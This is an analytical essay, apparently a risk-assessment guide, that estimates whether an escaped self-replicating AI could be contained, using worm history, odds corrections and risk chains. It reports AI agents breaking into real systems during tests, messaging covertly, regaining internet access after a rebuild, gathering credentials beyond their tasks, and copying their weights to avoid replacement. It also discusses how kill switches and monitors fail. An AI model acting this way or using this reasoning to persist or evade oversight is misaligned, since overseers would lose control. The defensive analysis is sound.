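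Anthropic's models could reach real systems without breaking out of their test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the environment online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also testing them without the extra safeguards that it adds to its public models.

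Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but analysts can't apply this rate to other tests. All three involved the same partner's test environment, so they aren't independent. The run count also includes every run in which a model could have gone online, whatever its task.

Both companies described break-ins, but neither is known to have reported that a model copied its weights to an outside machine or that any copy kept running there. The models presumably ran on their developers' servers throughout, in which case ending the test would have stopped them. The models reached systems that nobody had meant them to attack, but none of the reported incidents meets the earlier definition of an escape, because none is known to have left a working copy on an outside machine.

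### Persistence outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that AI systems had shown persistence only in laboratory settings. The experiments published since then are more realistic, with break-ins, copies of copies, real machines in four countries and a worm that ran for a week. But all of them took place on equipment the researchers controlled, so they don't contradict the report's finding.

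These experiments also provide little evidence on how hard a copy would be to remove. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could take over from lost ones and reinfect cleaned hosts, but nobody cleaned any hosts during the seven days. Air and colleagues ended their chain while the last copy was still working. In both cases the researchers could have switched off every machine involved, as happens in most laboratory outbreaks but in almost no real ones.

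Nobody seems to have found a self-sustaining AI worm in the wild by early December 2026. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton). One could exist undetected, since Stuxnet spread for about a year before anyone reported it, but a program that moves gigabytes of weights between machines would be harder to miss.

The list of cases therefore still has no row for an escaped AI system. Because there have been no escapes, the persistence rate is undefined, not 0%. Laplace's rule gives 50% for zero cases, but that is just the rule's starting assumption.

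## Where AI differs from past worms and how to adjust

The record of past worms can be a starting point for AI only if analysts adjust for the differences between worms and AI systems. Some differences would make an escaped AI system harder to remove than Conficker, and others would make it easier.

Applying these corrections to odds keeps the chance from rising above 100%, however many corrections the analyst makes. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The starting point is the 44% chance that an outbreak outlasts both the one-month limit for containment and the one-year limit for eradication, which gives odds of 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. An analyst who thinks some feature of AI doubles the odds gets 1.57, a chance of 61%. Halving the starting odds instead gives a chance of 28%.

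The 44% applies to outbreaks that have already become large, and some features of AI mainly affect whether a single copy grows into a large outbreak. An AI system that has reached 100,000 machines, for example, has already overcome the difficulty of finding suitable hardware. Counting that difficulty again in full would make the outbreak look easier to end than it is.

### Patching against a program that finds new flaws

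A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. Conficker and Mozi had several, but their developers had to add each one, so defenders could list the weaknesses they needed to fix. Guan and colleagues argue that such a list no longer works against a program that devises a separate attack for every machine it targets.

Suppose there are ten common flaws, each present on 10% of machines independently of the others. A worm that can exploit only one flaw can enter 10% of machines, and a patch that everyone installs reduces this to zero. A worm that can exploit all ten can enter 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If everyone patches one flaw, it can still enter 61%. In the epidemic model, the infection rate β barely falls, so a single patch won't push the outbreak below its threshold.

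Some flaws are more useful to a worm than others. Halstead and Righetti identify the main bottleneck for damaging worms as "elite exploits", which work without any action by the user, give the attacker extensive control of the machine, and affect widely used software. The Toronto group planted common weaknesses in its test network, and a program that can exploit those may still be unable to write a worm like WannaCry.

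Rohlf argued in *AI Replication* (2024) that attackers seldom get to study remote systems closely enough to find previously unknown flaws, and that no existing model could exploit systems in real time as a serious escape would require. This was reasonable in October 2024 but is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found such flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used them to run their own code there, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

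Rohlf's objection still partly applies to small models. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal research system about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, and the agents responsible used an enormous amount of reasoning. The models that fit on television boxes make frequent mistakes. Nobody has yet shown a system that is as inventive as the July agents and as portable as these household models. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, so a worm with both traits may be possible before long.

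Defenders can also take measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the Toronto worm. This difference between AI and older worms matters more in homes than in offices, because a company with a competent security team can do these things within hours, while the owner of a cheap camera can't.

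### Programs that respond to defenders

Malware operators have often adapted to defenders. Conficker's developers raised the number of domain names it generated each day from 250 to 50,000, and Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet within months of its takedown. An AI system might adapt without a human operator, leaving police with no one to arrest.

The July incident provides some evidence. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal software service since May, and had also used it to reach the internet. In early July their activity overloaded the service. Security staff blocked one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. OpenAI says it finished the rebuild on 8 July. By the end of that day, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. They later gained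 access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

But the repair was not an attempt to stop the agents. The people leading it did not know about the message board, although another team had noticed some of the activity in late May. When an alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the model's weights. OpenAI could do this because the model was running on its own machines.

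The same limit applies to most of the kill switches that companies have proposed since. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders now have to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes unless they can identify it as a false alarm. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and keys an agent needs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), would require companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their advanced models. These measures should make escapes less likely, but none of them reaches a copy on somebody else's computer, and Stuxnet spread beyond its developers' control even though they had an uninstall routine.

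One older proposal might still work after an escape. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested AI chips that stop running without a valid licence. An escaped copy would then have to get into a machine with a licensed chip. The countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree on the scheme, and it would not affect other devices, such as television boxes.

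To account for an AI system that responds to takedowns, an analyst can use the record of botnets with active operators. In all four takedowns with a known outcome, the botnet came back. That record already includes the effect of operators repairing the damage, so adjusting again for responsiveness would count it twice.

### Rogue replication and the cost of a copy

Worms use other people's machines without paying for them. An AI agent could do the same, or it might earn money and rent computers like any other customer. In November 2024, the evaluation group METR described this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed about how large a population of these agents would become.

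Scale depends on whether a copy earns more than it costs to run. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that an H100 chip running a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price, which implies a current price of about $17,000. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments ran on two of these chips, so a copy would have to earn about $33,000 a year to pay its rent. A copy that earns twice that can pay for a second copy, while one that earns half loses its hardware once its savings run out. This is the threshold from the epidemic model, with income in place of the infection rate and rent in place of cleanup.

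Rohlf, who is skeptical of AI takeover, thinks agents could plausibly earn enough to keep running through freelance writing, programming, and the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Crime pays far more. The average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million by his estimate, enough to rent the hardware for 150 copies of an agent for a year. In at least one reported case, an agent has taken resources without permission. According to Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

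But the same figures are also a reason to doubt that the population would become very large. Patel expects the price of computing power to rise as models become more useful, because businesses will pay more for it. A rogue copy of a model would have to compete with lawful copies for both customers and chips, while hiding from the police. If it earned its money from ransomware, it would also attract the investigators who look for ransomware gangs. And a rented server is easier to take away than a hacked router, since the hosting company can close the account.

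Since 2024, AI systems have gained many of the abilities that METR's scenario requires. In tests, models have broken into servers and installed working copies of themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models attacked real systems during testing. Meanwhile, company policies have given autonomous replication less weight. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The disagreement about scale remains unsettled because no experiment has tested whether agents can earn enough to support a growing population.

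### Regrowth from a single copy

The last copies of an old worm are usually harmless, but a few surviving copies of a capable AI system might be dangerous if they could restart the outbreak.

The epidemic model gives the conditions for this. If β is greater than the cleanup rate δ, the chance that at least one of k surviving copies starts a new outbreak is

1 − (δ/β)^k.

When copies spread twice as fast as people remove them, a single surviving copy has a 50% chance of regrowing the population, three have an 88% chance between them, and ten have a 99.9% chance. Defenders would therefore have to find practically every copy. If people remove copies faster than they spread, the survivors die out however many there are, though it may take years.

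So regrowth depends on whether β stays high after defenders respond. The main reason to expect that with an AI system is that it can find new ways in, so an analyst who has already made a large correction for this ability should add little for regrowth. Ordinary worms can also regrow, as Mozi may have done, when owners leave the flaws unfixed.

An escaped model may also be available from lawful sources, which is a new complication. In Air and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested it. If the escaped system uses an open-weight model, anyone can still download the weights after defenders delete every rogue copy, as with Mirai's source code. "Eradication" then has to mean that no copy is running without permission, because thousands of people may be running the same model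 legitimately.

### Moving and running a large model

Size is the most obvious disadvantage of an AI system compared with a worm. The time in seconds to send S bytes over a connection of R bits per second is

t = 8S/R,

because a byte has eight bits. The table applies this to programs of different sizes.

| Program | Size | At 20 megabits a second (a home upload) | At 1 gigabit a second (a fast office network) |
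|---|---|---|---|
| Very small worm | 400 bytes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.000003 seconds |
| Larger worm | 500 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Small AI model | 5 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Medium-sized AI model | 50 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 6.7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

A 50-gigabyte model is 125 million times as large as the smallest worm. SQL Slammer, also only a few hundred bytes long, could try thousands of addresses in the time a home connection takes to send a tiny fraction of such a model.

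Yet transfer time alone would not prevent a large outbreak. If every copy sent the 50-gigabyte model to one new machine at a time over a home connection, and every attempt succeeded, the number of copies would double every 5.6 hours and pass 100,000 after 17 doublings, or about four days. In Palisade's uninterrupted chain across four countries, each step averaged 54 minutes, including the break-in and installation. At 1 gigabit a second, sending a 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take only about seven of those minutes.

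Security researchers put more weight on how visible the traffic would be. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security quoted by Landymore, compares sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He thinks even a medium level of monitoring would make the results of such experiments look far less alarming. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it needs.

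They are probably right about well-run company networks, but their argument is weaker where nobody monitors the traffic, as in most homes. Downloading the weights from a popular website is also less conspicuous than sending them from one office computer to another. And a worm doesn't have to put the model on every machine. In Guan and colleagues' design, weak devices send their queries to infected machines with GPUs, so only the machines with GPUs need the large file.

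This arrangement makes the machines with GPUs more important, and they are relatively scarce. Palisade's smaller Qwen models needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Limiting an outbreak to such machines doesn't by itself shorten the cleanup much, since going from 10 million infected machines to 100,000 reduces the time to the last copy by only 29%. The owners' vigilance helps more, because they pay a lot for these chips and are likely to investigate when somebody else is using them. More capable systems won't escape such constraints altogether. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics.

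Using household devices would solve the shortage of machines, but they are extremely slow. Suppose breaking into the next device takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. At the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic's researchers got from 15 television boxes, that reasoning would take about three days. An H100 serving many requests at once might produce that many tokens in under a minute.

A model spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If each box has a 95% chance of staying online and infected for a day, all 15 last the day only 46% of the time. The system could keep spare boxes to replace the missing ones, but then each working copy needs more boxes. A slow outbreak gives defenders time to respond if they know about it.

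### Neglect

Conficker survived partly because it no longer did anything to its victims, so hardly anyone was still trying to remove it. If people believed that an AI outbreak endangered them, they would presumably try much harder to remove it, and estimates of its duration based on past worms would then be too long.

Removing 100,000 copies within a year would require a half-life of about 22 days. The median half-life for Conficker was about a year and a half, so cleanup would have to be 25 times as fast. This is possible in principle, since the Morris worm had a half-life of roughly three days, but restarting a machine removed that worm.

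Governments also have powers that they have barely used against botnets, such as ordering internet providers to disconnect infected customers. Most people would probably accept this to prevent a catastrophe, though nobody would accept it for a worm that slightly slows down a video recorder.

However, neglect doesn't explain everything. Conficker infections kept rising long after much of the security industry had begun working together against the worm. The owners of the infected computers had to act themselves, and many didn't.

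People also have to recognise a grave threat before they can respond to it. OpenAI took almost two months to understand what its own agents were doing on its network. Governments could also lose time working out who is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the players found that they needed to do this before they could shape an international response. An AI system that stayed quiet might get as little attention as Conficker did in its later years, even if it was far more dangerous.

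### Extreme measures

If ordinary cleanup failed, governments might consider measures that nobody would use against a worm. Vermeer examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The scenario was an AI system that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic danger.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to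 the power grid, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still do enormous harm, because hospitals, banks and public services rely on it. It would also be difficult. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | What the US government would have to do | Why it might fail |
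|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Take control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably abroad | An AI system might find routes through smaller and private networks |
| The directory of internet names | Shut down 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without the directory |
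| Physical connections | Disconnect cables and exchange points around the world | There are over 1,500 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links |

Disabling the 10 or 20 largest internet exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But a shutdown would at best contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove the copies without using the internet. Sites that switched off their email during the Morris worm outbreak had the same problem on a small scale, because they missed the instructions for stopping the worm.

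Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find its copies and delete them. The defenders' tools could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could steal. But a tool independent enough to win might itself be hard to control. The worm that somebody released against Blaster in 2003 was a simple version of this idea, and it didn't eliminate Blaster.

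Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative, and concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. The study shows that an assessor shouldn't lower the estimate much on the grounds that somebody could turn off the internet. It doesn't show that an escaped AI system would be unstoppable, because it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

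### Escapes that are not attempts to spread

Most people who wrote worms wanted them to spread and designed them to do so. An AI system might escape for another reason. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the test would not accept it.

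An AI system like this has no particular reason to make thousands of copies of itself. If one ended up on an outside machine, there might be only a handful of copies, in which case estimates based on past worms would overstate how hard they are to find and remove.

But a system's behaviour can change along the way. Some of the July agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Air and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. A spare copy is a sensible precaution against failure for an agent with almost any long-running task, as Rohlf accepts for the sake of argument.

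The correction therefore depends on the scenario. It could be substantial for an accidental escape, but none is needed when a criminal releases an AI worm, because the criminal wants it to spread just as much as the author of any other worm does. Several of the experts Live Science interviewed considered criminals the more realistic concern.

### Defenders' AI and slow patching

Rohlf expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers, because the same models that can exploit flaws can also find and fix them first. He says large worms declined partly because security and patching improved, but also because good exploits became too valuable to waste on a noisy worm, defenders got better at organising sinkholes, and computers on the internet became less alike.

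Most of these obstacles would also hinder an AI system, and the need to avoid detection might hinder it more than it would a small worm. The clearest exception is the variety of computers, which stopped older worms because one exploit worked on only one kind of system. Guan and colleagues' program, however, spread across Linux, Windows and household-type devices in the same network. They suggest adapting it to find and patch flaws before an attacker reaches them. Clark imagines defensive agents that circulate on the internet like white blood cells.

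If such agents entered other people's computers, they would face the same legal limits as the FBI's removal of PlugX, which covered only computers in the US. Defensive AI will probably be most useful to organisations that run it on their own networks, which are already better protected than most home networks.

Detection by AI is also unreliable. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. The tests simulated sabotage by a model inside the company, where defenders can see much more of what a model does than they could after an escape.

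Writing patches faster won't help much if owners are slow to install them. Suppose AI cuts the time from the discovery of a flaw to the release of a patch from 30 days to one, and half of owners install the patch within 90 days of its release. The time from discovery until half the machines are patched falls from 120 days to 91, only about a quarter less. Attackers can also use a released patch to locate the flaw, which helps a worm that can read about new flaws and exploit them within days.

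### The size of each correction

Each size in the table is a factor that multiplies the odds that a large AI outbreak outlasts both the one-month limit for containment and the one-year limit for eradication. A factor above 1 means that AI is harder to remove than a past worm. The sizes are judgements, and other analysts may reasonably choose different ones.

The factors shouldn't all be multiplied together, because several overlap and some apply only to particular scenarios. For example, if a model is large enough to need data-centre chips, the correction for scarce hardware applies but the one for slow household devices doesn't.

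| Difference from past worms | Direction | Rough size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds new ways in after a patch | Harder | 2 to 4 | Medium |
| Responds to defenders without a human operator | Harder | 1.5 to 2, or 1 if the starting rate comes from botnets with active operators | Medium |
| Earns or steals computing power | Harder | 1 to 2 | Low |
| Regrows from a few surviving copies | Harder | 1 to 1.5 beyond the correction for new ways in | Medium |
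| Large files and visible traffic | Easier | 0.3 to 0.7 on monitored networks, about 1 in homes | Medium |
| Needs scarce and expensive chips | Easier | 0.3 to 0.7 for large models, 1 for household devices | Medium |
| Runs slowly on household devices | Easier | 0.5 to 0.9 | Low |
| People make a serious effort to remove it | Easier | 0.2 to 0.7 once they recognise the danger, 1 before | Low |
| Governments can use extreme global measures | Slightly easier | 0.9 to 1 | Medium |
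| Was not trying to spread | Easier | 0.3 to 1 for an accidental escape, 1 for a deliberate release | Low |
| Defenders use AI themselves | Easier | 0.6 to 1 | Low |

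## Putting the estimate into a risk model

After making the corrections for AI, an assessor has an estimate of the chance that a large outbreak outlasts efforts to remove it. To estimate the risk, the assessor also needs the chance that such an outbreak happens and the chance that it does serious harm.

### Five conditional chances

The usual way to combine these is to multiply them along a chain:

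risk = escape × growth × no containment × no eradication × harm

Each factor is the chance of that event given that everything to its left has happened. Worm history helps estimate some of these factors much more than others.

| Link | Question | Evidence from worms | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Does a working copy start on a machine where nobody chose to run it? | Very little, because people released most worms on purpose | Security at AI companies, reported incidents, criminals' skills |
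| Growth | Does that copy become thousands? | A rough rate with a guessed denominator | Replication experiments |
| No containment | Is it still growing 30 days after discovery? | Three of seven known cases | Speed of detection |
| No eradication | Is a copy still working a year after discovery? | All three of the worms that defenders failed to contain | Corrections for AI |
| Harm | Does it do serious damage? | Damage figures, mostly poor | What the system can do and what its instructions are |

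Containment and eradication are better treated as one link. With two links, Laplace's rule gives 4/9 for three failures in seven and 4/5 for three in three, for a product of 36%. Applied once to the combined outcome, it gives the 44% that the previous section started from. The evidence is the same, but the rule pulls estimates from small counts towards 50%, so splitting a step in two changes the answer. Halstead and Righetti give more general reasons to keep such models short. Extra parameters make it harder to see which assumption drives the result and are more likely to be correlated, which amplifies errors.

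The thirty days run from discovery, which may come late. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and nobody noticed until late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) cautions that most of these finds are small and many are unconfirmed. Nobody has reported that the agents copied themselves, so this was not an escape as defined here. But an AI worm that doubled every three days and went unnoticed for two months could double 20 times, growing from one copy to about a million if it could find enough machines.

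### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group builds a self-copying AI system around an open-weight model small enough to run on household devices, and that "serious harm" means at least $10 billion of damage. The inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts.

The persistence link starts from odds of 0.79, equivalent to the 44% probability. The corrections come from the ranges in the previous section, excluding those for regrowth and stolen computing power because they overlap.

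| Correction to the odds | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds new ways in after a patch | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Responds to defenders without a human operator | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Runs slowly on household devices | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| People make a serious effort to remove it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Defenders use AI themselves | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All five multiplied | 0.18 | 1.18 | 5.04 |
| Chance of outlasting both time limits | 12% | 48% | 80% |

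In the middle case the corrections almost cancel out, so the estimate is close to the one for ordinary worms, but this depends on the scenario. If a large model that needs data-centre chips escapes by accident, three corrections replace the one for slow devices. With middling values for visible traffic (0.5), scarce chips (0.5) and no attempt to spread (0.6), the chance falls to about 17%.

For growth, the example uses the rate at which released programs became major worms. Nobody knows the total number of releases, so the three values correspond to totals of roughly 10,000, 1,000 and 200.

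| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: the group releases a working system this year | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth: it reaches thousands of machines | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Persistence: it outlasts both time limits | 12% | 48% | 80% |
| Harm: it does at least $10 billion of damage | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Yearly risk | 0.00006% | 0.04% | 2.4% |

The middle result is about one in 2,600 a year. The high result is 40,000 times the low one, which is less useful than it looks, because it takes four pessimistic guesses at once and compares them with four optimistic ones. If the inputs are independent, the assessor can combine the ranges by taking the ratio r of each high value to its middle value and calculating

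ln R = √(Σ (ln r)²).

Here the four ratios are 2.5, 5, 1.67 and 3, which gives an R of about 9 and an upper figure of 0.35%. The same calculation gives a lower figure of 0.001%. The inputs probably aren't independent, though. A more capable model would be easier to turn into a working worm, would spread further and could do more damage, so the range should be somewhere between the narrow one and the wide one.

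The chain also leaves out outbreaks that do their damage quickly, as NotPetya did. If one in ten of the large outbreaks that defenders contain or eradicate in time caused $10 billion of damage, the middle result would rise from 0.04% to 0.06%.

### Which input matters most

To find out, change one input at a time and leave the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Risk at its low value | Risk at its high value | Ratio |
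|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 0.010% | 0.096% | 10 |
| Growth | 0.004% | 0.19% | 50 |
| Persistence | 0.010% | 0.064% | 7 |
| Harm | 0.010% | 0.12% | 12 |

Growth affects the result most, but the worm record has the weakest evidence on it. The record covers persistence best, but this factor has the least effect, since the middle result would only about double, to 0.08%, even if nobody could ever remove a large AI outbreak.

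Better evidence on persistence could lower the estimate a great deal but couldn't raise it much. The table uses 44% as an exact figure, but it comes from seven cases, and its interval runs from 10% to 82%. Combining the ends of that interval with the low and high corrections gives a persistence of 2% to 96%, which is nearly as wide as the range for growth.

### The GovAI model of AI-assisted worms

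Halstead and Righetti's model of the damage from worms like WannaCry, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest published attempt to carry worm history over to AI. It divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists with a budget of $1,000 to states with a thousand specialists. Each class i has a capability, the chance that its members could launch such a worm within a year, and a willingness, the chance that at least one member would want to. Multiplying the two gives p_i, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then

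1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

Each bracket is the chance that a class does not attack, and ∏ multiplies the brackets together. Multiplying the result by the damage from a typical attack gives the expected damage.

For example, Halstead and Righetti think there is a 33% chance that states such as North Korea and Iran can write the necessary exploits and a 4% chance that one of them would use them this way, which gives a 1.3% chance of an attack. For the most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia, the figures are 95% and 3%, which gives 2.9%. The chance of an attack from either class is 1 − 0.987 × 0.971, or about 4%. Hobbyists add almost nothing because they can't write the exploits, even though somebody among perhaps a million of them would almost certainly be willing to attack.

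AI could remove that obstacle. In the study's scenario, anyone can download a model that has no safeguards and enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such exploits within three months. In the summer of 2025, the researchers surveyed 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Under this scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, 3.5 times the figure without further AI progress. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the corresponding figure.

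With only eight experts, replacing one or two of them could have shifted the median noticeably. The researchers had also picked experts who were easy to reach, and only four took part in the second round. Estimates differed widely on some questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to launch such a worm, and the median superforecaster gave 90%, while Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 4%.

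The tripling is probably more reliable than the percentages, since someone who overestimates the starting risk is likely to overestimate the later risk too. Respondents seem to have overestimated the starting risk, as their median estimates of yearly damage from worms, even without better AI, were $10 billion to $15 billion. This is about ten times what the historical record implies, and Halstead and Righetti consider these estimates implausible.

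None of these figures is the probability of losing control of an AI system, because the model covers damage by human attackers and leaves out how long a worm survives. An assessor can use the model for the harm link, and for the escape link when the threat is a deliberate release, but needs other evidence for the links between them.

The formula also exposes a weakness in the worked example, which allows for at most one release a year. If twenty groups each released a system, and each had the middle chances of growth, persistence and harm, the yearly risk would be

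1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.48 × 0.2)^20,

or about 3.8%, a hundred times the middle result. That is too high if all twenty use the same published code, because they would mostly fail together. Still, the number of people trying may matter more than anything else in the chain once the tools are public. Halstead and Righetti came to a similar view of their own model and wrote that, in retrospect, they would have preferred a separate parameter for the number of attackers.

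The survey's forecast dates now look too late. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (the main text puts both a year later). In early 2026 Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative, although they didn't think the threshold had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

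### The Rogue Replication Timeline

A scenario with dates is another kind of quantitative forecast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a widely read example. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative version in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human control in mid-2026.

In Ånestrand's scenario, a developer builds the first model capable of this in early 2026. About six months later somebody releases a similar model openly, and people set copies loose, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. There are about 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026, a million by the following spring and 1.7 million by mid-2027. About 70% of the November copies exist to earn money, 20% to wage cyberwarfare for states and 3% to cause destruction, and the rest have other goals.

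If the first wave had begun with a single copy in July, the population would have needed to double about once a week to reach 100,000 by November. After that it doubles roughly every six weeks. Ånestrand explains in a comment on the LessWrong version of the scenario that growth doesn't continue indefinitely because the models are so large that there is computing power for a few million copies at most.

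The scenario depends on three assumptions that an assessor would want to test. The first is that copies earn more than they cost to run, which no experiment has shown. The second is that developers release a capable enough model without catching the danger first, though one LessWrong reader objected that they could use a stronger model to check it. The third is that governments can't remove all the copies without shutting down most data centres. This sets the no-eradication link close to 100%, and worm history has little bearing on it because most of these systems rent their machines instead of infecting them.

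The forecast of models' abilities was fairly good. By May 2026 researchers had shown an open-weight model breaking into prepared servers and leaving copies that could do the same. But the predicted outbreak has not come true. By early December nobody was known to have found a single self-sustaining rogue system, let alone 100,000. It is hard to believe that so many are hidden, because renting computing for them would cost $3.3 billion a year, at the previous section's estimate of about $33,000 a year for a large model.

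Models misbehaved sooner than in the original *AI 2027* scenario, although the mass replication in Ånestrand's version is late. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios after the German wiki incident that "we undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early".

A missed date is weaker evidence against a scenario than against a probability forecast. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group had filled in many details it considered individually unlikely. He recalled giving the particular AI goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Ånestrand's 100,000 copies likewise illustrate what a fast outbreak might look like, but an assessor shouldn't enter that number into a model as an expected value.

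### Judging someone else's estimate

These questions will expose most of the serious problems in an estimate.

1. What exactly counts as lost control, and within what period? A figure for "still running somewhere after a year" can be twice the figure for "neither contained nor eradicated".
2. Does each chance begin where the one before it ends? A rate for major worms doesn't apply to a single copy on a single server.
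3. How many independent cases are behind each number, and who chose them? The answer may be seven, or none.
4. What did the analyst do with worms whose endings nobody has recorded?
5. Which scenario is it? A small model on television boxes and a large one in a data centre need different corrections.
6. Did the analyst state the size of each correction for AI, and do any two of them count the same advantage twice?
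7. Is the result per release or per year, and if per year, how many releases does it assume?
8. Does it include harm from outbreaks that end quickly?
9. Which input moves the result most, and is that the input with the best evidence or the worst?
10. When did the analyst last update the assumptions about what AI can do?

An analyst should also be able to say in advance what would change the estimate. The table gives some candidates.

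| Observation | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an open-weight model that can write exploits as well as Mythos | Raise escape and growth |
| A small model copies itself across devices that researchers have not made vulnerable on purpose | Raise growth |
| An AI agent pays for its own servers for several months | Raise growth, and the correction for earning computing power |
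| A study finds many forgotten worms that died out within days | Lower growth |
| Internet providers start disconnecting infected homes within hours | Lower persistence |
| Defenders remove a real AI outbreak within weeks | Lower persistence sharply |

An analyst should give the last of these much more weight than another worm from 2003, because it would be the only case that needed no correction for AI. If it were simply counted as an eighth case in the worm record, it would lower the 44% only to 40%.

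A year without a large outbreak, by contrast, should change the estimate very little. In the worked example, the yearly chance of a large outbreak is 0.01% in the low case and 5% in the high case. If the two cases start out equally likely, a year without a large outbreak lowers the probability of the high case from 50% to 49%.
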